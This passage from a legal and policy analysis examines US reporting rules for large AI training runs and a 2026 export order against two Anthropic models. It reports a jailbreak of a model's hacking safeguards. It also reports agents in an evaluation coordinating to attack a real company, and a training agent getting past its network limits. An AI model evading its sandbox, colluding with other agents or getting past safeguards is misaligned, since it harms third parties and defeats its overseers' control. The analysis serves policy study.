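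The Court has been stricter about inspections. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest registers for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. In June 2015, the Court voted five to four to strike down the duty to show them on demand, according to SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*. The city could punish a hotelier for refusing, without first giving him a chance to have someone neutral review the demand. The ruling left the duty to keep the registers in place. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) suggests that the missing step could resemble a subpoena, which the recipient can contest before complying.

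California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to give customer records to the attorney general on request, so it would have needed to let them challenge a request before being penalized. The federal proposal relied mainly on standing reporting requirements, but the department could also have sent follow-up questions. It would have been wise to let a provider challenge a question before fining it for not answering.

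Businesses that the state regulates closely, such as gun dealers and mines, have less protection against inspections. Hotels don't belong to this group because they pose no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", as quoted in *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (Los Angeles Times, 2015). A legislature could declare that computing clusters pose such a risk, but it would need better evidence than their size, and courts might hesitate to agree because cloud hosting has no long history of close regulation.

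*Patel* protects the hotelier, not the guest, so a cloud provider that wants to stay on good terms with the federal government can hand over its customer records unless a statute forbids it.

### The Stored Communications Act

A 1986 privacy law appears to forbid the training reports, as Salgado and Litt (2024) argue in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*. Salgado was Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Litt was the top lawyer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so neither is a habitual opponent of government access to data.

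The Stored Communications Act covers companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services". They may not give customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant, except with the customer's consent or in narrow cases such as an imminent risk of death. The Commerce Department's proposal defines cloud services in almost the same words, so it would require providers to send the department, without being asked, the names and payment details that the act bars them from disclosing.

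The department could reply that IEEPA, the emergency-powers act behind the proposal, lets the president demand records and reports about the transactions it covers. Salgado and Litt answer that a general law from the 1970s doesn't override a later, more specific one, and that Congress could have written an exception for national emergencies but didn't. Their argument seems stronger, but no court has tested it because the proposal never became a binding rule. The proposal doesn't mention the conflict between the two laws.

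CDT says the consent exception doesn't apply to the scheme as proposed. A provider could add a clause to every large contract saying that the customer agrees to the report, but a court might doubt that customers have consented freely if the government makes every provider insist on the clause.

The department could instead let providers keep the records and subpoena them later. CDT accepts that a subpoena is enough for basic customer details, but thinks records of IP addresses may need a court order. But officials would have to suspect that a particular run exists before they could subpoena its records, and the reports were meant to alert them to runs they didn't know about.

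Developers can report their own training without this difficulty because the act restricts providers, not their customers, which is another argument for the developer reports used in Europe and three American states. The act would, however, complicate the idea that providers should ask for proof of a developer's notification and contact the government if there is none, because doing so would disclose a customer record. A provider could instead refuse to start the run until it saw the proof, without disclosing anything.

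The November 2026 export rule partly avoids the problem, perhaps by accident. It leads foreign data centres to tell exporters about their customers, and the act doesn't stop a provider from giving customer records to another private company. For direct reports from American providers to the government, the cleanest solution would be for Congress to amend the act.

### Identity documents and European law

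CDT considers the proposal's record-keeping duties intrusive, though it does not claim that they are illegal. To show that a customer is American, a provider would in practice want a passport or a permanent resident's card, because foreigners can also get driving licences. It would probably keep a copy in case an auditor asked for it. Stolen copies would expose journalists, dissidents and other vulnerable customers, and a collection of passport copies would attract the hackers the rule was meant to stop.

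CDT adds that keeping foreign customers' details, including login times, for two years after an account closes conflicts with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which often requires companies to delete personal data they no longer use. The regulation protects people, not companies, so it covers the names of Fjordlys's founders and the login records of individual engineers, but not the company's name or its computing total. Norway is outside the EU but applies the regulation.

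Under the GDPR, a company can normally justify handling personal data by citing a law that requires it, but only if that law is European, so an American reporting rule doesn't count. The regulation also restricts transfers ordered by a foreign court or agency unless an international agreement covers them. There are exceptions, including one for important public interests recognised in European law. A provider might rely on that exception for a training run with serious security implications, but it would be much harder to rely on it for two years of login times from an ordinary retail website.

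Most of this conflict disappears if the report contains no personal data. The department could learn nearly everything it needs about Fjordlys's run from the company's name, its registration number and the technical details, and ask for the founders' names only if something looked wrong.

### What a report could give away

A competitor could use the operations and dates in a provider's report to estimate Fjordlys's budget and guess when its next product will appear. A thief would be more interested in how the company protects its parameters. A developer's own report would contain even more, including the results of its safety tests.

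The main constitutional protection comes from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and Congress later allowed the agency to disclose some of it and use it when considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, which the government may not take without compensation. Whether there was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978 the law promised confidentiality, so breaking that promise could be a taking. After 1978 Monsanto knew the agency might disclose its data and submitted it anyway in exchange for permission to sell its products, so it had no claim over that data.

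Requiring a confidential training report therefore takes nothing from Fjordlys, but officials might have to pay compensation if they published the report after promising to keep it secret. The company's claim would be weaker if a statute had provided in advance that the reports would be public. A court might still treat Fjordlys differently from Monsanto, because Monsanto got a licence in return for its data, while Fjordlys would only keep its existing ability to rent computers.

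Other laws make publication unlikely. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, exempts such information. The Defense Production Act and the export control statute have their own confidentiality rules.

Leaks are a more realistic danger than publication. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into the commerce secretary's email account. The following year, the Commerce Department proposed that developers notify it of their training plans by email. Even if the department did nothing improper, a foreign intelligence service that obtained its central collection of reports would learn which companies were training the largest models, when, and how well they guarded the results.

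Reporting can also reveal one company's secrets to another before the government receives anything. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objects to making resellers share customer information with their suppliers, because resellers guard their customer lists closely and sharing them would hurt their business. A supplier that knows who the customers are can offer them a lower price. If Google had to report on a model that Anthropic was training on its machines, it would have to ask a competitor about past break-ins and planned completion dates. The customer could send those answers directly to the government and give the provider only a receipt.

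### Reporting, publishing and restricting code

The First Amendment limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it. A company required to tell an agency how many chips it has rented is technically being compelled to speak, as is anyone who files a tax return, but courts rarely object to requirements to report routine facts.

Courts object when a report exposes people's political associations. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state attorney general the names of their major donors in confidence. The state had collected the lists from thousands of charities but hardly ever used them to start an investigation, and it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential documents online. The Court said the rule had to be narrowly tailored to an important interest and found that it wasn't.

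The ruling doesn't cover an ordinary commercial training run, which reveals no one's politics. In *California Bankers*, the Supreme Court also considered a similar claim about associations premature, because the government had not asked for that kind of information. But the identity checks would affect far more people than the reports. Activists who rent a server for an anonymous website might have to identify themselves, and American courts have long protected anonymous political speech. This supports the worry in the Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) that the checks threaten free speech online. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition reads the definition of cloud services as broad enough to cover blogging platforms, and compares the resulting requirement to a licence to use the internet.

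Requiring a company to publish information raises different issues from requiring a confidential report. Governments can fairly easily require a business to publish plain facts about its products, such as ingredients. Judges are more sceptical when a company has to publish opinions on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to explain how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The safety frameworks that California, New York and Illinois require contain both plain facts about procedures and judgements about which risks count as catastrophic. A developer could challenge the requirement to publish those judgements as compelled opinion, but it could not make the same argument against having to report confidentially that a run will use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

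The government interferes most with speech when it restricts code itself. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Whether this protection extends to model parameters is unsettled. Researchers publish and study parameters, but nobody can read a trillion numbers the way programmers read source code. Courts would have to decide the question if the government banned the release of parameters, but not if it only required reporting, because Fjordlys could still train its model and publish it.

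IEEPA also doesn't let the president regulate the exchange of "informational materials" such as books and films. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition doubts that the department can use the act to regulate the transmission of information, which the coalition considers central to the proposal. The department could answer that it is regulating the rental of machines, whatever the customer computes on them. That answer is good for a report triggered by the number of operations, but weaker for one that depends on whether a model could generate disinformation, as the proposal's definition partly does.

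### Rules for foreign customers only

The 2024 proposal would require a report on Fjordlys but not on an American competitor that trained the same model. This distinction is easy to defend under the Constitution. Congress and the president have wide freedom to treat foreigners differently, much more than the states have, and foreign companies operating abroad generally can't invoke the Constitution at all. Fjordlys, which is in Oslo, could not rely on the Fourth Amendment even if its records were as private as Chatrie's movements. Any objection would have to come from its American provider, asserting the provider's own rights.

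*California Bankers* also gives a practical reason for the distinction. The government can subpoena an American developer and question its staff, but it has little power over a company with no American offices, so the cloud provider may be the government's only source of information. This reason applies to a Norwegian company as well as a Chinese one, and it doesn't show that foreign models are more dangerous.

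The distinction also affects Americans, since providers would have to check everybody to find the foreigners, and a login that appears to come from Ohio may come from anywhere. Providers also face penalties for missing a foreigner and none for turning one away, so the cheapest policy for a small provider may be to refuse customers with foreign names or addresses. Banks already avoid whole groups of customers for this reason. (A June 2026 order against two Anthropic models also excluded foreign employees.)

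Extending the reports to American developers would make the scheme fairer but more vulnerable legally. American companies can invoke the First and Fourth Amendments, and IEEPA gives the government no power over purely domestic rentals. The constitutional objections in this section therefore apply mostly to a broader scheme than the one the department proposed. After *Miller* and *California Bankers*, a narrow factual report on American customers would probably survive those objections.

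### The comparison with banks

Bank reporting has grown over fifty years to millions of reports a year. In the 2023 fiscal year, American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and about 20.8 million reports on large cash transactions, according to the Treasury's financial crimes office. The Commerce Department assumed far fewer reports, only 500 notifications, when it estimated its own costs for the cloud proposal.

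A bank files a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like a possible crime, and it is not allowed to tell the customer. It files a cash report on any cash transaction over $10,000, even if nothing about it seems suspicious. A report on a large training run resembles a cash report because size alone triggers it. The cash threshold also shows the risk of writing a fixed number into a rule. It has stayed at $10,000 since the 1970s, when that sum bought what more than $70,000 buys today, so banks now report many ordinary payments that would have been too small to report when the rule was written.

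Official findings on the reports' usefulness are mixed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and reported in 2020 that about 72 per cent had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. A later GAO review found that law enforcement had looked up only about one in twenty of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Investigators evidently value being able to search the reports, but they never read most of them. A defender of the reporting rules can reply that nobody knows in advance which report will matter.

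The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites a September 2023 finding by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications that the identity checks in order 13984 were unlikely to reduce abuse of American servers by foreign attackers and might cause friction with allies. A hacker who needs one cheap server can use a stolen identity. The finding has little bearing on training reports, because it's much harder to pay for 120,000 GPUs under a stolen name.

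Cost estimates also differ widely. The department expected an identity check to take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites a 2022 survey of banks in which a single customer review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews, and the banks were examining more complicated customers than a student who wants a free trial. Still, the department's figure looks too low for checking a company with several foreign owners. Checking a million ordinary accounts would cost $39 million at the department's figure and $500 million at the survey's lowest.

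The same prices hardly matter for frontier training. A $4,500 review adds less than 0.002 per cent to Fjordlys's $259 million contract. Even if each of the 235 models that Epoch projected above 10²⁶ operations by 2030 needed a separate review, the total would be about $1.1 million. Delay would cost far more. A 31-day review begun on 1 March would finish on 1 April, just as training was due to start. A 210-day review would end in late September, and 120,000 chips reserved at $3 an hour each cost $8.6 million for every day they stand idle. Reports that don't require approval avoid this cost, as long as providers don't treat a pending review as a reason to wait.

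The GAO's 2020 report found that compliance took about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the three smallest banks it examined, and less than 1 per cent at the three largest. Identity checks on every cloud account would probably also burden a small web host proportionally more than Amazon. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2024) saw promise in the proposal's exemption for providers with good defences against abuse, provided they got enough time to build them. Reports on frontier training would hardly affect small hosts, because they don't have 100,000 GPUs to rent.

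Banks watch for money laundering, which is a crime, whereas training a large model is lawful. A bank's suspicion gives the police something to investigate, but a training report may give officials nothing to act on. Confidentiality is also harder to protect because there are few customers for large training runs. Removing the name from a bank report hides the customer fairly well because the report is one of millions. If a training report describes 100,000 GPUs in Abilene, anyone in the industry can guess whose they are.

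### Safeguards

A high threshold removes more of these problems than any other safeguard. If providers had to identify and report only customers planning runs above 10²⁶ operations, the scheme would not affect the student, the blogger or the small web host. The department planned to publish its technical conditions, such as a threshold, as "interpretive rules", which agencies can issue without public comment. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argues that conditions with binding legal effect need the ordinary rulemaking procedure. The coalition is right that companies should have a chance to comment on a threshold that determines whether they face a fine.

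The department could also limit the report to the customer's name, the estimated operations, the dates and the provider's location, and request more only for a stated reason. It could direct questions about past break-ins to the developer. Prompts, training data, code and parameters should stay out of the reports, since they are the material most likely to require a warrant and the most valuable to a thief. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked that providers be allowed to rely on what customers certify about their models. That is reasonable for facts the provider can't observe, such as a model's purpose, but not for the number of chips, which the provider lists on its invoice.

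Limits on later use address the fear that officials will lawfully use reported information for other purposes, which confidentiality rules don't prevent. Trade negotiators might want to know a foreign company's plans, and a department that buys AI services might want to know its suppliers' costs. A statute could restrict the use of reports to assessing security risks and checking compliance, and require a court order before anyone used them in an unrelated investigation. The restriction would have to cover other agencies that receive copies. The statute would also have to specify whether officials can use a report as grounds for ordering a developer to stop a training run, because developers will be less candid if they can.

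CDT wants providers to destroy identity documents promptly after verifying a customer, and to keep less information for a shorter time. This would work well for passports, but investigators may need computing records to find out who trained a model years after the run ended. A sensible compromise would be for providers to delete personal documents within weeks and keep the company's name and computing total for as long as the model is in use. The government could delete its own copy on a fixed date unless an investigation was open.

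Judicial review matters most when officials want more than the standard report. Under *Patel*, the recipient of a demand must have a chance to contest it before being penalized. After *Miller*, Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which generally requires federal agencies to notify a bank's customer before they obtain the customer's records, and lets the customer object in court. A cloud customer could have the same right. In a few cases the government would want to keep its interest secret, but a judge should decide whether it can. A judge already does under the Stored Communications Act, as *DC Circuit Strikes Down Social Media Subpoena Gag Order* explains. The appeals court ruled in 2025 that prosecutors could not decide for themselves which of their subpoenas a social media company had to keep secret.

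Court proceedings can easily take longer than a 30-day training run. The delay does little harm if the dispute is about a report, because the customer can keep training while the judge decides. If officials had ordered the provider to disconnect Fjordlys, the company could win its case in June but would already have lost the chips it had reserved for April.

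## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unless it obtained a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department let a limited group use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The order was a full intervention, unlike a report on a training run, and it took effect within hours.

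### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The safety of releasing Fable 5 to the public therefore depended largely on its safeguards.

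Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a later dispute over who could use Mythos, which Anthropic had first released in April. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. It also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The events of 12 June may therefore have had more than one cause.

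Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider, tested Fable 5 after its release and found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

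The two sides describe the next day differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

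The letter did not forbid Americans to use either model. But it threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so the company cut off everyone. If it had already run identity checks like those in the 2024 cloud proposal, it might have kept its American customers, but it would also have needed proof of nationality from a user base that it put at hundreds of millions. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House official, warning that people should "expect to have to prove" their citizenship to use Anthropic's models.

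The shutdown also alarmed allies. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason to develop European AI. Kerry (2026) points out in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the administration had been trying to persuade other countries to buy American AI.

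### The letter and the deemed export rule

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without a draft rule or public comment. BIS had previously used this method to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement covered any export of the two models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located", as quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

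An export order could apply inside the United States because of the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an American company shows a controlled design to a Canadian engineer who is in California on a work visa, the law counts that as an export to Canada. The rule does not cover releases to US citizens or green card holders, who are not considered foreign persons. Anthropic had to bar its foreign employees without green cards from the models, even those who had worked on them.

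Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the model's reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using this regulation against all foreigners. The department could argue that any foreign user might pass results on to a hostile service, but an American user could do the same.

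A bigger difficulty is that using a model may not export anything. A user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer, but never receives the model's parameters or source code. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under a 2016 BIS rule, potential access to technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. (The November 2026 rule on rented chips has a somewhat firmer basis, because someone did export the chips.)

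The department's best reply may be that a foreign developer could use a model's answers to train a competitor, a technique called distillation. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. As Harvard Law Review argues, it is hard to see why laborious copying should matter for a model if it doesn't matter for ordinary software.

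Rozenshtein offers the department another argument. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology, and the user does receive the answer. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

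The legal case is strongest for employees who handle the parameters directly, because they have access to the technology itself. Rozenshtein notes that a control on these employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with software developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. The company describes the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential" in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later, so there was little left for a judge to suspend.

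### How serious the jailbreak was

Presenting the government's case, the White House adviser David Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown that Fable 5 could be made to work as a cyberweapon. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic, instead of dismissing the problem, had moved to fix it or pause access.

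Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. The company said that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. When it later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do this too, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

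If these results are right, the order denied attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests and had reason to want this outcome. But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and she also thought the government's response was out of proportion to the report's contents. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. He said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does such assessments. S&P Global's (2026) coverage of the hearing reports no test results from him that contradict Anthropic's.

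The government's worry is still reasonable, because only the safeguards separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Someone who gets past them for a harmless task may later get past them for a dangerous one. Anthropic says it prepared for this by setting the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small breach would not give access to the dangerous abilities. It also argues that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and that a general standard of withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this jailbreak.

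An administration official gave Axios a simpler criterion, saying that other models were not national security threats because none was as capable as Mythos. That would explain why the government acted only against Anthropic, but not why officials raised no objection before 9 June even though they already knew what Mythos could do.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the department knew who would be using it.

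Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. In a letter seen by Reuters, he gave three undertakings by Anthropic as the reason, according to Sobhan:

- to look for security risks and deal with them before they cause harm
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick added that the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

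Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the original order is harder to defend. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes complaints within days of the relaunch about restricted coding tasks and refusals of basic biology questions.

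In its own announcement, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The proposed ratings depend on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how much work an attack still takes, and how easily others could find the technique. If weaker models can do everything in the Amazon report, that jailbreak would score very low on the first factor.

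States usually collect reports before they intervene, if they intervene at all, but here the department intervened first and obtained a promise of reports in return for ending the intervention. The commitment to cooperate on protocols is also broader than the order, because it covers future models, while the letter of 12 June concerned only two models.

### The request to OpenAI

The White House also asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed without receiving an order, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). It released the model more widely in July.

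An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the arrangement. After the order against Anthropic's models, OpenAI could hardly treat the White House's request as optional. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

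### What triggered the order, and the missing procedure

In the published accounts, officials objected to what the finished model could do and questioned whether its safeguards worked. They did not object to the amount of computation used to train it or to Anthropic's use of rented machines. The order would have applied in the same way to a model that SpaceX had trained on its own chips. A cloud provider's report on the training run would have included a chip count and some dates, but nothing about a jailbreak that researchers found only after the release. Amazon could raise the alarm because it had tested the finished model, which any customer with the right skills could have done.

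The order also left Anthropic free to train other models, although its foreign employees could not use the two best ones in their work.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had told Anthropic the facts behind its concern and given it a chance to fix the problem, whether other models had the same ability, and what it would take to lift the order. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for controls on emerging technology. Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said none was required, because "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the process used for licences. But Lutnick had cited the act's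 section on emerging technology, and Kessler's answer doesn't settle whether the act itself required a review.

Acting without notice could be justified if a jailbreak really had put a powerful hacking tool in the hands of the public, because attackers could have used it during weeks of consultation. But neither urgency nor secrecy explains why the letter gave no reasons. Officials had been discussing the problem with Anthropic since that morning, and the letter was confidential when the department sent it. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute and on the basis of technical facts. If the letter had given reasons, the company could have tested the government's claim against other models that weekend, and a court or an independent reviewer would have had something specific to examine.

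## What would justify stopping or restricting a model

The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic gave no reasons for restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so other developers could not learn from it what might bring an order against their own models. Members of Congress have since proposed several tests, which differ in almost every respect. Whatever test a legislature chooses, officials who want to stop or restrict a model should be able to answer five questions:

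1. How grave is the harm they fear?
2. How strong is the evidence that this model could cause it?
3. Can they wait until the developer releases the model?
4. Would a milder measure remove most of the danger?
5. Who decides, and who can overturn the decision?

The evidence needed to justify intervention depends on the harm officials fear and the measure they propose. Fairly weak evidence may be enough when they fear a pandemic, but not when they fear a few stolen passwords. A minor, reversible measure, such as disconnecting a model from the internet for a weekend, also needs less evidence than a permanent ban. The size of a training run is only weak evidence, because it suggests that a model will be capable but does not show what it can do.

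### Harm before release

A model trained by reinforcement learning on practical tasks can affect other people's computers during training if the barriers around it fail. To score a model's attempt at a programming task, for example, the developer has to let it run commands and use other software. A model that acts through such tools is called an agent. A common argument for waiting to intervene is that training can't hurt anyone, because an unreleased model is only a file of numbers on the developer's disks. This was nearly true when developers trained models only on text, because predicting the next word affected nothing outside the data centre.

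The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, not training. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI had not released the model involved and said the agents were in an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. The evaluation organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The hacking was expected, since OpenAI had prompted it, but it should not have reached a real company.

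On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the limits on its network access and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. A chatbot query is trivial compared with a break-in, so there is still little evidence of harm from training. But the network limits failed in a training run too, and the same failure could have had worse results with a different task.

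A law that applied only to training would have missed the July incident, and one that applied only to released models would have missed both. It makes more sense to regulate all of development, including tests and the developer's internal use of a model.

Neither incident shows that large training runs are dangerous in themselves. A smaller model with the same tools might also have escaped if the barrier had been weaker, while a much larger model trained only on text would have had no way to reach another company's servers. Officials worried about this kind of harm would learn more by asking what a model can connect to than by counting the operations used to train it.

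The July incident also shows how late the evidence can arrive. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Officials who relied on reports from the developer could not have acted during the attack.

The risk of theft is another reason to intervene before a model is released. If someone copies an unreleased model's parameters, the government cannot recall the copies by a later order. This risk justifies requiring good security during training, but not stopping the training of a model that the developer protects well.

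### Licences before training

Licensing lets the state decide whether a developer may proceed before it starts. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting so that officials know who is building them, and ways to enforce the standards, which might include requiring a licence to develop or deploy a model. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that a model can spread quickly once it exists, so a state that acts only after harm may be too late.

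In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Their later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would mainly restrict release instead. Developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme and could not deploy an advanced model without complying. Neither proposal has become law.

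Licensing a training run is difficult because the model does not exist when the developer applies. Officials can examine the planned number of operations, the security of the site and the barriers around any agents, but they can't test the model. They would therefore be licensing the developer's precautions, which is reasonable for dangerous work, but a published standard and inspections could probably achieve much of the same result.

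Waiting for a licence is also expensive, because a developer pays for rented chips while they stand idle. The developer could apply earlier, but it would then have to describe a training run that its engineers had not finished designing. Large companies can cope with this uncertainty more easily than small ones, so a licence requirement may protect the existing leaders from competition.

Congress has also considered measures similar to licensing. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud infrastructure. The bill's definition of a covered model included both general-purpose models and those designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, nuclear development or hacking. It lapsed when the last Congress ended in January 2025.

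The most restrictive current proposal would pause all large training runs. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* describes companion bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would restrict systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is operating. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

These bills come closest to treating size alone as grounds for stopping a run. Their supporters can argue that nobody knows how to make the next generation of models safe and that a pause is the only way to gain time. But Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would also stop developers from repeating work that has since proved fairly harmless. A developer could not exempt itself by showing that its model was safe, because the pause would end only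 when the government had built its review process.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The most detailed pending proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), written by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Exceeding that compute threshold brings a model under the act but is not enough to justify an order.

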